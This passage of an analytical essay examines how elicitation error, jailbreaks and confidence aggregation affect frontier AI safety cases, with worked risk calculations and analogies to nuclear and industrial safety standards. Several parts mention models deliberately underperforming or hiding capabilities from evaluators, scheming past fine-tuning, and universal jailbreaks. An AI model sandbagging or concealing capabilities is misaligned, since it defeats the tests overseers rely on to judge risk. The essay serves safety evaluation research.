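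Clymer and colleagues also simulate safeguards failing suddenly after release, when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the system to answer any request. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold because novices need time to make use of the system, so a developer that can fix or withdraw it within a month would be fast enough. This is a useful test of a response plan, but the three-month figure depends on the example's inputs. With a more capable system, novices would succeed sooner and the developer would have less time.

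The model has six main assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge are false. One is that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, which leaves out people who would never have tried without AI. They call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and recommend caution when a safety case is sensitive to its details. A developer has to vary those details to find out whether the caution applies.

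### How one capability error compares with a weaker safeguard

A smaller model makes it easier to compare inputs. The following example is illustrative, and only the size of the capability error comes from a real test. Let

$$N = A\,(1-b)\,p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $N$ is the expected number of successful attacks a year, $A$ the number of attempts, $b$ the share that safeguards block, and $p$ the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds. Capability is $x$, measured in doublings of the model's time horizon. At $x=0$, half of the unblocked attempts succeed. A model at $x=-5$ would have to double its horizon five times to get there.

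With 100 attempts a year, 90% of them blocked and $x=-5$, the result is 0.067 successes a year, or one every 15 years. If the testers used too small a token budget, this estimate is too low. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger budget made the measured time horizon seven times as long, which is 2.8 doublings. Correcting $x$ by the same amount, from $-5$ to $-2.2$, raises the result to about 1.0 a year, 15 times as many. By comparison, the number of successes doubles if the safeguards block 80% of attempts instead of 90%, and rises tenfold if they fail completely.

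It would be easy to conclude that capability is the input to worry about. But the result depends on how steeply success rises with capability, and the example simply assumed a slope. With an adjustable slope $k$, the formula becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}}.$$

The table repeats the calculation for four slopes. Weaker safeguards, blocking 80% instead of 90%, double the number of successes in every row.

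| Slope $k$ | Successes at $x=-5$ | Successes at $x=-2.2$ | Increase from the capability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 2.5 | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 0.067 | 1.0 | 15 times |
| 2 | 0.00045 | 0.12 | 267 times |

At a slope of 0.2, the ranking reverses and the weaker safeguards matter more than the capability error, partly because the gentle curve starts from a much higher risk. But the ranking still reverses if the analyst starts every curve at 0.067 successes a year. The capability error then multiplies the result by 1.7 at a slope of 0.2, less than the weaker safeguards do.

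The effect of a small change in capability is

$$\frac{d\ln N}{dx} = k(1-p).$$

The proportional effect of a capability error on the chance of success, $p$, grows with the slope and shrinks as $p$ approaches one. The error therefore matters most, in proportional terms, for a model that seems far too weak to be dangerous. Once most unblocked attempts succeed, further capability changes little and the safeguards matter more. With a very steep slope, success also goes from rare to nearly certain over a narrow range of capability. At $k=10$, going from half a doubling below the midpoint to half a doubling above it raises the chance of success from 0.7% to 99.3%.

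Sampling all the inputs doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the number of attempts and the unblocked share are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and capability by 1.4 doublings. For small errors around the starting point, capability accounts for about 67% of the variance in $\ln N$ at a slope of 1, 30% at 0.5 and only 4% at 0.2. A simulation that draws 100,000 values from the wrong curve will give a precise but misleading result. The analyst has to vary the shape of the curve as well, just as the nuclear regulator asks for checks on calculation methods as well as data.

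There is little evidence about the right shape for the curve, and the shape may differ between the steps of an attack. Experts at SaferAI's workshop expected that, as benchmark tasks became harder, AI's help with getting into a network would stay flat, then jump, then level off. They expected its help with gaining higher privileges inside the network to increase slightly and roughly steadily. The first pattern resembles a steep logistic curve and the second a gentle one, so an elicitation error could matter greatly for one step and very little for another.

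Uncertainty about capability also raises the expected number of successful attacks, even if no one has found an error in the estimate. If the true value of $x$ is normally distributed around $-5$ with a standard deviation of 1.4, the average result at a slope of 1 is 0.16 successful attacks a year, about two and a half times the 0.067 calculated from the best guess. The average is higher because an overestimate of capability can remove at most 0.067 attacks a year, while an underestimate can add far more. Testers are also more likely to miss an ability than to credit the model with one it lacks, so a symmetrical distribution probably understates the risk.

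### What a trial can measure

A developer could replace some of the guesswork with an experiment that compares people who have AI with people who don't. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026. Novices attempted laboratory biology tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, which was the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Pooling results across tasks gave a separate estimate of 1.4-fold uplift, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

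The trial is therefore consistent with AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed at a typical task, or more than two and a half times as likely. So few people completed the whole set that the primary result provides little evidence about small differences. An analyst who enters only the 1.4 in a risk model leaves out most of what the trial found. Entering the whole interval as a multiplier makes the highest estimate of harm 3.5 times the lowest, even with all other inputs fixed. If a workflow has several steps and the same multiplier applies to each, the difference compounds, as it did in the ransomware model.

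The trial also measured what those novices managed to get out of those models. This is an advantage if the risk model concerns similar people, because the result already reflects their skill at elicitation. It is much less informative about experts with better tools, or about models released since. Murray and colleagues relied on expert judgement partly because such studies are expensive and can only test existing systems. They consider a realistic trial impossible for some attackers, such as a leading state's espionage unit.

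## How doubt about an input reaches the top claim

Most AI safety cases are trees of claims with no numerical risk model, so nobody can calculate how the harm would change with a different capability figure. Doubt about elicitation enters near the bottom of the tree, and its effect on the top claim depends on how the claims in between are connected. One way to trace this effect is to give each claim a probability of being true and combine the probabilities from the bottom up.

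Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, using Assurance 2.0, the method that reviewers later applied to DeepMind's scheming case. The probabilities describe confidence in the argument, not the chance of harm. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20. If a developer is 95% confident that its model poses no unacceptable risk, the other 5% is the chance that the claim is wrong, but a wrong claim doesn't always lead to a disaster.

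### Combining the probabilities

Barrett and colleagues chose the part of the safety case that concerns new kinds of cyberattack. The claim is that the developer could detect such an attack and take the model offline, all within seven days. Three stages have to work, and each has its own evidence and a side-claim, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. Barrett and colleagues made up the probabilities to illustrate the method.

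| Stage | Claim is true, given the evidence | Side-claim is true | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh probability, 80%, covers the side-claim that no time is lost between stages. If all seven are independent, confidence in the seven-day claim is their product:

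$$0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56 \times 0.80 \approx 0.17.$$

Assurance 2.0 also offered a more cautious rule, the sum of doubts. If $p_i$ is the confidence in claim $i$, the doubt is $1-p_i$, and

$$P(\text{all true}) \ge \max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Big).$$

The seven doubts here add up to 150%, so the lower bound is zero. The chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the claims are related, so Barrett and colleagues are wrong to write that this rule also assumes independence.

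To reach 95% overall, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3% under either rule. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in a judgement about the future, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product.

The arithmetic in the shutdown example also applies to elicitation. Balesni and colleagues listed four assumptions behind an inability argument, including that elicitation brought the model close to the limit of its capabilities. A developer who is 95% sure of each assumption, and treats them as independent, can be only 81% sure that all four hold.

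### Why longer arguments score lower

If a top claim depends on ten claims, each held with 95% confidence, and the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If they may not be independent, the ten 5% doubts add up to at most 50%, so the confidence is at least 50%. With twenty claims, the product is 36% and the lower bound is zero.

Real safety cases can be much longer. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) counted the elements in six published cases from various fields. The cases averaged about 370 elements, including 110 pieces of evidence. If a top claim depended on all 110 pieces of evidence being sound, and each independently had a 99% chance of being sound, confidence in the claim would be 33%.

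Part of this decline is justified, because an argument that relies on more things has more ways to fail. But the score also falls when an author writes down an assumption the argument already relied on. If the developer above left out the elicitation assumption, its confidence would rise from 81% to 86%, even though the testers would be just as likely to have missed something. Barrett and colleagues point out that a more thorough case therefore tends to get a lower score. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the score by hand to compensate, but such adjustments are subjective and hard for others to reproduce.

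In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who invented the method, no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the result for the top claim is always very low and barely reflects the structure of the argument. They now choose a rule according to how the claims support the conclusion. When each claim covers a separate hazard, they average the confidence in the claims, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In their example, three hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the corresponding claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%.

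That figure is better read as the share of the risk that the case has dealt with. It can't be the probability that all three claims are true, because one of them has only an 80% chance of being true. The share may help a manager decide where to spend money, but it is less suitable for an inability argument, which fails if the model has even one capability that could cause the harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby keep the older rules for some steps, and discuss Barrett and colleagues' shutdown sequence as one of those steps. An inability argument has much the same structure, because good elicitation does not help if the tasks are irrelevant or the threshold is too high. The low scores are therefore harder to dismiss for an inability argument than for safety cases in general.

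### When either of two claims is enough

Some arguments have a spare. DeepMind's case, for example, needs the model to lack only one of two capabilities. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the events that the model has the first capability and that it has the second, despite the test results. The argument fails only if both occur:

$$P(F_1 \cap F_2) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1).$$

Suppose the developer has a 10% doubt about each of two claims that the model lacks a capability. If the errors are independent, the chance that both claims are wrong is 1%. If a single elicitation flaw would make both wrong, the chance is 10%, and the second claim adds no further assurance.

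Even a modest chance of a shared flaw removes most of the benefit of having two claims. If there is a 5% chance that a badly built scaffold hid both capabilities, and the rest of the 10% doubt about each claim is independent, the chance that both claims are wrong is about 5.3%, nearly all of it from the scaffold. The flood that disabled both pumps in the reactor example had the same effect.

When several claims must all be true, shared errors make it more likely that they are. If ten such claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 95% if the claims are only ever wrong together. When errors are shared, assuming independence is therefore pessimistic for a list of necessary claims but optimistic for a claim with a backup.

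Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar calculation for ordinary software. An engineer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. But the engineer is only 90% sure that the methods are different enough and sufficient together, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by 0.9 and get about 89.5%.

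This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the extra analysis can't have made the testing worse. The formula gives no credit for the case where the methods overlap. For evidence that overlaps completely, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the higher of the two figures, here 95%. The higher figure is also a sensible default when the same team tests two inability claims with the same scaffold.

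### What a failed test is worth

The probabilities at the bottom of the tree must come from evidence, which in an inability argument is mostly tests that the model failed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous capability. Let $d$ be the probability that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. Assume that a model without the capability always fails.

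A model can then fail in two ways. It may have the capability and escape detection, with probability $p(1-d)$, or it may lack the capability, with probability $1-p$. After a failed test, the probability that the model is capable is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+1-p}.$$

The table gives some results.

| Probability before the test ($p$) | After a failure, $d=50\%$ | After a failure, $d=90\%$ | $d$ needed to get down to 1% |
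|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.1% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% | 97.6% |
| 60% | 43% | 13% | 99.3% |

If a developer initially thinks a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a test that catches nine capable models in ten doesn't detect it, there is still about a 4% chance that the model has it. The developer's confidence in a negative result should therefore depend on the initial estimate as well as the test. If a developer uses the same test on each new model, and each is more likely than the last to be dangerous, a negative result justifies less confidence each time.

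Another way to put this is that a failed test multiplies the odds that the model is capable by $1-d$. At $d=90\%$ the odds fall tenfold, and at 50% they only halve. Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence with measures such as Good's, which compares how likely the evidence $E$ would be if the claim $C$ were true and if it were false:

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}.$$

If $C$ is the claim that the model lacks the capability and $E$ is a failed test, the strength of the evidence that $E$ provides for $C$ is $\log\frac{1}{1-d}$, which depends only on $d$.

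Running more tests helps only if they would miss a capable model for different reasons. Two failed tests with $d=90\%$ lower the probability that a model is capable from 30% to 0.4% if their misses are independent. But if there is a 5% chance that the scaffold would hide the capability from every test, the probability can't fall below 2.1%, however many tests the model fails with that scaffold. Only a different kind of elicitation could lower it further. Another failure with the same scaffold adds little because it is hardly surprising after the first. Barrett and colleagues describe the general principle that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone.

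### Why $d$ is rarely measured

To measure $d$ directly, testers would need a set of models that they knew from other evidence had the dangerous capability, so that they could count how many the test detected. No such set exists for the capabilities that safety cases address. The experiments with password-locked models come closest, but they estimate $d$ only for the kinds of hiding that researchers built in.

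The value of $d$ also depends on more than the test itself. A capable model might fail because of a short token budget, a missing tool or deliberate underperformance, and $d$ depends on these causes and how likely each one is. It also depends on how far the model is above the threshold. A model far above it should be easier to catch, unless it is also better at underperforming on purpose.

Assurance 2.0 leaves such probabilities to experts. Barrett and colleagues found that it specifies neither how the experts should arrive at them nor how strong the evidence has to be. They had no experts available, so they tried a substitute based on the Delphi method, in which a panel makes estimates, sees a summary of everyone's answers and revises. Their panel was 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. They asked it how likely each of the template's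 defeaters was to hold up:

- Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation: 73%.
- The developer has limited visibility of later enhancements to the model: 62%.
- Models scheme and get around fine-tuning: 19%.

Over ten repetitions, the estimates for these three had standard deviations of only four to seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, and it does let an outsider reproduce the figures. But it is weak evidence that they are right, because the panel's 50 copies of one model share the same training and probably the same mistakes. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the Metaculus forecasting site. Someone could look up the answers to all of those questions afterwards, but nobody can check whether a test missed a capability, at least until the capability appears somewhere else.

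### Whether the numbers help

Bloomfield and Rushby give a historical example for each side of this dispute. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

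The best-known criticism of quantifying confidence comes from Graydon and Holloway at NASA, who examined 12 proposals for doing so. According to Rushby (2017), they altered the examples given in the proposals and found that every method could produce implausible results. Rushby thinks this happened because the methods treated a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignored its logic. Barrett and colleagues also cite *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), in which 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive opinion.

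People also misread the results. *Certus* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears "0.93 confidence" and concludes that the system has a 7% chance of failing. It proposes that assessors be able to use words such as "high" and "certain" instead. Each word has a defined place on an underlying scale, which should reduce the risk that people interpret the same word differently.

The effort required is a weaker objection. Diemert and Weber estimate that three leading methods would take 13 to 26 hours for a case with about 350 elements. They assume an average of five minutes for each piece of evidence. That is enough time to check that somebody approved a document, but far too little to work out how often a test would miss a dangerous model, so an AI developer would spend most of its time on a few difficult inputs.

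Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the confidence numbers are useful for comparisons but not as absolute values. In the shutdown example, one defeater is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. Under Barrett and colleagues' assumptions, refuting it would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about whether the company would follow its own shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20%. A team could reasonably start with detection even if it didn't believe any of the three figures.

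Bloomfield and Rushby's original manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for mainly deductive arguments and a systematic search for defeaters. Assessors check the logic, then deal with the defeaters, and only then assign confidence. Until they have settled a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. A developer that accepts the 19% estimate for scheming models therefore can't just subtract 19 points from its confidence, because it has no confidence figure for the top claim until that doubt is resolved.

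*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* does not assess overall confidence in the case, because the case still had unresolved defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also gives no confidence figure for its reworked version of the case, on the grounds that the case is too immature.

This rule stops a developer from using a high score to hide a known gap, but it is hard to follow for elicitation because somebody might always find a better prompt or scaffold. A developer that can't remove the doubt has to accept it as residual and show that the risk it poses is negligible. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 provides no method for showing this. The developer would have to estimate how likely it is that its tests missed a dangerous capability, which requires $d$.

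## Back-calculation from an acceptable risk to a tolerable error

A developer that can't measure $d$, the chance that its tests would reveal a dangerous capability, can still work out how high $d$ would have to be, and likewise how small the elicitation gap would have to be. Back-calculation, which engineers have used for decades, starts from the result the developer is willing to accept and solves for the error at which that result would no longer hold. The developer then only has to argue that the real error is smaller.

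### Sizing a safety device

Imagine a pressure vessel in a chemical plant that would burst about once every ten years without protection, a rate of 0.1 a year. The company has decided to tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, or 0.00005 a year. (Both figures are invented.) It plans to install a device that shuts off the inflow when the pressure gets too high. The highest tolerable chance that the device fails when the vessel needs it is

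$$\frac{0.00005}{0.1} = 0.0005,$$

or one failure in 2,000 emergencies.

The general formula appears in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. If $F_t$ is the tolerable accident rate and $F_{np}$ the rate with no protection, the device's average probability of failure on demand must satisfy

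$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \le \frac{F_t}{F_{np}}.$$

The standard groups such probabilities into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. According to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), level 3 covers probabilities from 0.0001 up to 0.001, so the vessel needs a level 3 device.

The tolerable accident rate can itself come from a back-calculation. A worked exercise in *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook* starts from a tolerable risk of one death in 100,000 years. One process failure in ten would kill someone, so the process can fail dangerously no more than once in 10,000 years. Without protection it fails once in 20 years. Dividing the two rates gives a tolerable failure probability of 0.002 for the protection, which falls in level 2. In a second exercise, ten sources of risk threaten people in the same place, so each source gets only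 a tenth of the tolerable death rate.

The formula also shows how far the engineers could underestimate the vessel's burst rate and still meet the company's target. If they buy a device that fails one time in 5,000, they meet the target as long as the unprotected vessel would burst no more than $0.00005/0.0002 = 0.25$ times a year, which is 2.5 times their estimate of 0.1. They therefore only need to know whether the true rate could plausibly be above 0.25.

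Analysts might get this calculation wrong by overlooking a cause of the accident. Chambers compares two versions of layer of protection analysis, a technique that derives a required failure probability from a target accident frequency. One version considers a single initiating event, such as a stuck valve, and the other considers several. If three separate faults could each burst the vessel once in ten years, the unprotected rate is 0.3 per year, and a device that was good enough for one fault no longer is, even though the estimate for each fault was correct.

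The IEC also doesn't let a company claim a failure probability below one in 100,000 for a single system that acts only in emergencies. If the calculation requires a lower probability, the company has to add a different kind of protection or change the process.

### Setting a limit on radioactive waste

Operators of radioactive waste sites start from a limit on the radiation dose that a member of the public may receive. They model how someone could be exposed after the site closes, for example by drinking from a well or digging up the waste while building a house. They then calculate the dose that each unit of buried radioactivity would cause, and divide the dose limit by that figure to get the amount of radioactivity the site can accept.

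Suppose the limit is 0.3 millisieverts a year (the numbers are again invented). Each terabecquerel (a unit of radioactivity) of a substance would give the well drinker 0.002 millisieverts a year and the house builder 0.01. The site could accept 150 terabecquerels based on the well drinker's dose alone, but only 30 based on the house builder's, so 30 is the most it can accept. An operator who forgot about house builders would accept five times too much.

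Most sites take more than one substance, and all of them contribute to the same dose. If $A_i$ is the amount of substance $i$ at the site and $L_i$ the amount that would reach the limit alone, the operator has to keep

$$\sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i} \le 1.$$

The errors in a safety case share one allowance, just as a site that already holds 60% of the permitted amount of one substance can take only 40% of the permitted amount of another. Developers rarely treat the errors this way.

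### From a risk limit to a confidence target

The safety-device formula applies almost unchanged to an inability argument, with the developer's tests as the device. The tests are supposed to stop the release of a model that has the dangerous capability, and they fail when they miss that capability.

In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability would cause such an event once in 1,000 years, a rate invented for this example. If an unreleased or incapable model adds no risk, the highest tolerable chance that the developer is wrong about the released model is

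$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-4}.$$

The developer would have to be 99.99% sure that the model lacks the capability. If it thought before testing that there was a 30% chance the model had it, a negative result would be enough only if the test caught about 99.98% of capable models. Nobody has measured a dangerous-capability test to anything like that precision. If the developer added safeguards that independently made the event 100 times rarer, it would need to be only 99% sure that the model lacks the capability.

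### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

The confidence target takes the capability threshold as given, but back-calculation can also help to set that threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose doing so in three steps. First, the company or its regulator defines a risk threshold, the greatest likelihood of a given harm that it will accept. Second, it builds a risk model of the paths from an AI model's capabilities to that harm. Third, it finds the capabilities at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. For this last step, they suggest sensitivity analysis, extrapolation of trends and data on near misses.

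The simple attack model from the discussion of sensitivity analysis shows how this would work. It assumes 100 attempted attacks a year, of which safeguards block 90%, leaving ten. Suppose the developer will tolerate one successful attack every two years, or 0.5 a year. An unblocked attempt can then succeed at most 5% of the time. If $p^{*}$ is that tolerable chance, $k$ the slope of the success curve and $H$ the time horizon at which half of unblocked attempts succeed, the threshold is

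$$T = H \cdot 2^{x^{*}}, \qquad x^{*} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}}.$$

With an invented $H$ of 62 hours and a slope of 1, the threshold is about 8 hours. The table gives the threshold for other slopes and for a limit ten times as strict.

| Tolerable successes a year | Threshold at $k=0.5$ | Threshold at $k=1$ | Threshold at $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 8 hours | 22 hours |
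| 0.05 | 2 minutes | 1.6 hours | 10 hours |

A model with a two-hour horizon would be below the threshold in three of the six cells and above it in the other three. The stricter limit could be the result of the company dividing a total among ten kinds of misuse, as the handbook does with its ten sources of risk. Koessler and colleagues give a real example of such a division. The American limit for rocket launches used to be 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

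The threshold also depends on the period over which harm is counted. Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period would fit a company's business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A developer that counts only harm within a year of release would leave out any weapon that took longer, and so set the threshold too high.

### Who has put numbers on it

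METR came close to this back-calculation when its 2024 protocol linked a one-hour time horizon to a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, but it made that link by judgement rather than by solving a risk model for the horizon. Murray and colleagues used their risk models to estimate harm from a given capability, but someone could also solve those models for the capability that corresponds to a given level of harm.

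Companies have published much less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability, and none gave reasons in advance to believe that its thresholds would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

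The calculation needs both a severity of harm and a tolerable probability of it, and some of the frameworks gave only the severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. But Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept. OpenAI's numerical capability threshold for AI self-improvement was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Without a tolerable probability, outsiders can't check whether a fifth is the right fraction. Companies have since revised their frameworks, so these findings describe the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

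Ziosi and colleagues describe tying acceptance criteria to actual harms as an open problem. They mention that recent work on quantitative risk tiers and scenario-based risk models could make capability thresholds more robust. They also warn that capability thresholds are poorly suited to some risks, such as harm to fundamental rights, which may not show up in a model's performance at all.

The second calculation finds the largest elicitation gap a safety case can tolerate, and it needs only a score and a capability threshold. Yet neither Goemans and colleagues' cyber template nor DeepMind's scheming case includes it.

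### How large an error the case can bear

The following example is illustrative. The 8-hour threshold is invented, while the horizons are AISI's estimates for leading models on cyber exercises.

A developer tests its model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and measures a time horizon of 2 hours. The capability threshold is 8 hours. For a test score, the tolerable elicitation gap was the difference $T - S$. Errors in a time horizon are easier to express as multiples, so here the tolerable error is the ratio

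$$m = \frac{T}{S} = \frac{8}{2} = 4.$$

The inability argument holds as long as the model's true time horizon is no more than four times the measured one. In AISI's tests, raising the token budget to 50 million increased the horizon sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14. The error from the token budget alone therefore exceeds the fourfold limit, and a better scaffold or fine-tuning could increase it further.

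The developer may also want to know at what budget the case fails. AISI's two figures don't settle this, but the developer can interpolate between them. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget $B$, measured in millions of tokens, then

$$h(B) = 2\left(\frac{B}{2.5}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20} \approx 0.65.$$

Setting $h(B)$ to 8 hours gives

$$B^{*} = 2.5 \times 4^{1/\beta} \approx 21 \text{ million tokens}.$$

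The power law is a guess about the shape of the curve. If each doubling of the token budget instead added the same number of hours, the horizon would reach 8 hours at about 11 million tokens. If each additional token added the same amount, it would reach 8 hours at about 26 million. An attacker could easily afford any of the three budgets, since attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average. The developer can also check the interpolation cheaply by running the test at 21 million tokens.

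The margin shrinks with time as well. A safety case may cover a model's successors, as DeepMind's did for four months. If horizons double every $D$ months and the testing stays the same, a successor uses up the margin after

$$t = D\log_2 m$$

months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a fourfold margin lasts 9.4 months. This assumes that the original measurement had no elicitation gap at all. If the true horizon was already twice the measured one, half of the margin in doublings has gone and the case lasts 4.7 months.

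Better testing can therefore make a safety case expire sooner. At 10 million tokens, the power law gives a horizon of 4.9 hours. That leaves a margin of 1.6, which would last about three months, whereas the same model's margin had seemed likely to last nine. The growth rate is also uncertain, because AISI found a steeper trend at large budgets than at small ones. A developer that takes its doubling time from small-budget tests may overestimate how long the margin will last.

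### Why no best estimate is needed

A developer using a tolerable error only has to judge whether an error of that size is plausible. Estimating the elicitation gap itself would mean predicting what every attacker might achieve with prompts, tools and training that may not exist yet. In the example, the tolerable error is clearly plausible, because AISI has already observed a larger one. The inability argument therefore fails whether the true gap is sevenfold or twentyfold, and the developer can either test again with more tokens or argue from safeguards instead.

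A rough test may be good enough for a model far below the threshold. If the threshold were 200 hours, the same measurement would leave a 100-fold margin. A sevenfold error from the token budget would reduce that to about 14-fold, and a critic would have to explain what else could make the model's horizon 14 times as long.

Stating a tolerable error makes disagreements more specific. A reviewer who says only that the testers "could have tried harder" gives them little to respond to. If the developer claims that the safety case can tolerate a fourfold error, the reviewer can look for a known technique that improves comparable models by more than that. The developer can look for the same thing before publishing.

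Evidence about elicitation is often in different units from the capability threshold. Comparisons of scaffolds mostly give benchmark scores, and Davidson and colleagues measured improvements as equivalent amounts of training compute. Neither shows by what multiple a cyber time horizon would grow, so the developer has to convert these figures before comparing them with a fourfold margin. The conversion may be as uncertain as the elicitation gap itself. Where possible, it is better to repeat the elicitation experiment using the threshold's measure.

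Back-calculation also requires judgement about unknown techniques. An observed sevenfold gain shows that a fourfold error is plausible, but failing to observe a gain above fourfold doesn't show that such an error is implausible. Researchers may not have looked, or the model may be underperforming in a way that none of their techniques affects. Back-calculation is most useful for rejecting a safety case or finding its weakest input. To accept a case on this basis, a developer still needs a reason to think the largest plausible error is smaller than the tolerable one.

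### When several inputs are wrong

The fourfold figure assumes that elicitation is the only source of error. In practice, the measured horizon and the threshold can be wrong at the same time. METR's time horizons, for example, have error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. The table shows how much elicitation error the safety case can tolerate if the measured horizon is too short by chance, or if the 8-hour threshold is too high.

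| Horizon without chance error, same elicitation | Threshold really 8 hours | Threshold really 6 hours | Threshold really 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 3 hours | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 hours | 2 times | 1.5 times | none |

In the bottom right cell, the model has reached the threshold even with perfect elicitation. If $e_i$ is the factor by which each error favours the developer, the case survives only while

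$$\sum_i \log_2 e_i < \log_2 m.$$

This resembles the rule for the waste site, with errors in place of radioactive substances. A twofold measurement error uses up one of the two doublings in the fourfold margin. If the threshold is also too high by a factor of 1.5, and better elicitation would lengthen the horizon by another factor of 1.5, the errors multiply to 4.5 and the case fails. No single error exceeds the margin, so a developer that checks each input separately against all of it would pass all three.

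The effect is stronger in a risk model with many steps. Murray and colleagues put the harm from their ransomware scenario at $102 million a year without AI, with nine uncertain steps between an attempt and its success. Suppose a developer would accept an increase of $50 million, a figure invented for this calculation. If AI helps with only one step, it can raise that step's chance of success by 49% before the limit is reached. If it helps equally with all nine, the tolerable increase at each step is

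$$\left(\frac{152}{102}\right)^{1/9} - 1 \approx 4.5\%.$$

Few uplift tests could detect a change that small. A developer that back-calculated each step separately and found 49% every time would badly overestimate its margin, because a more capable model could well help with all nine steps.

The developer can avoid counting the same margin several times by deciding beforehand how much of it each error may use. In the example, the developer might allow one doubling for measurement, half a doubling for the threshold and half a doubling for elicitation, which would leave room for an elicitation error of only about 1.4 times. Such an allocation is partly arbitrary.

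### When the threshold is arbitrary

A tolerable error is only as meaningful as the threshold it is calculated from. If a committee chose the 8-hour threshold because it sounded dangerous, dividing it by 2 gives a precise number of doubtful value. Deriving the threshold from a risk limit helps, but someone still has to choose the limit, and societies have chosen very different ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. In the attack model above, with a slope of 1, a limit 100,000 times as strict would lower the capability threshold by a factor of about 3,000, from 8 hours to about 10 seconds.

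Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them. They think expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as multiple layers of defence, should count too. In their view, a company might reasonably keep a capability threshold that looks too high given its risk estimates, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings large benefits.

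That flexibility is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company move the threshold after seeing the test results. In the example, the sevenfold error from the token budget invalidates a safety case with an 8-hour threshold. If the company raises the threshold to 16 hours, the tolerable error becomes eightfold and the case holds, although the model hasn't changed. Setting the threshold before testing would prevent this. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue for setting risk thresholds in advance, because companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable.

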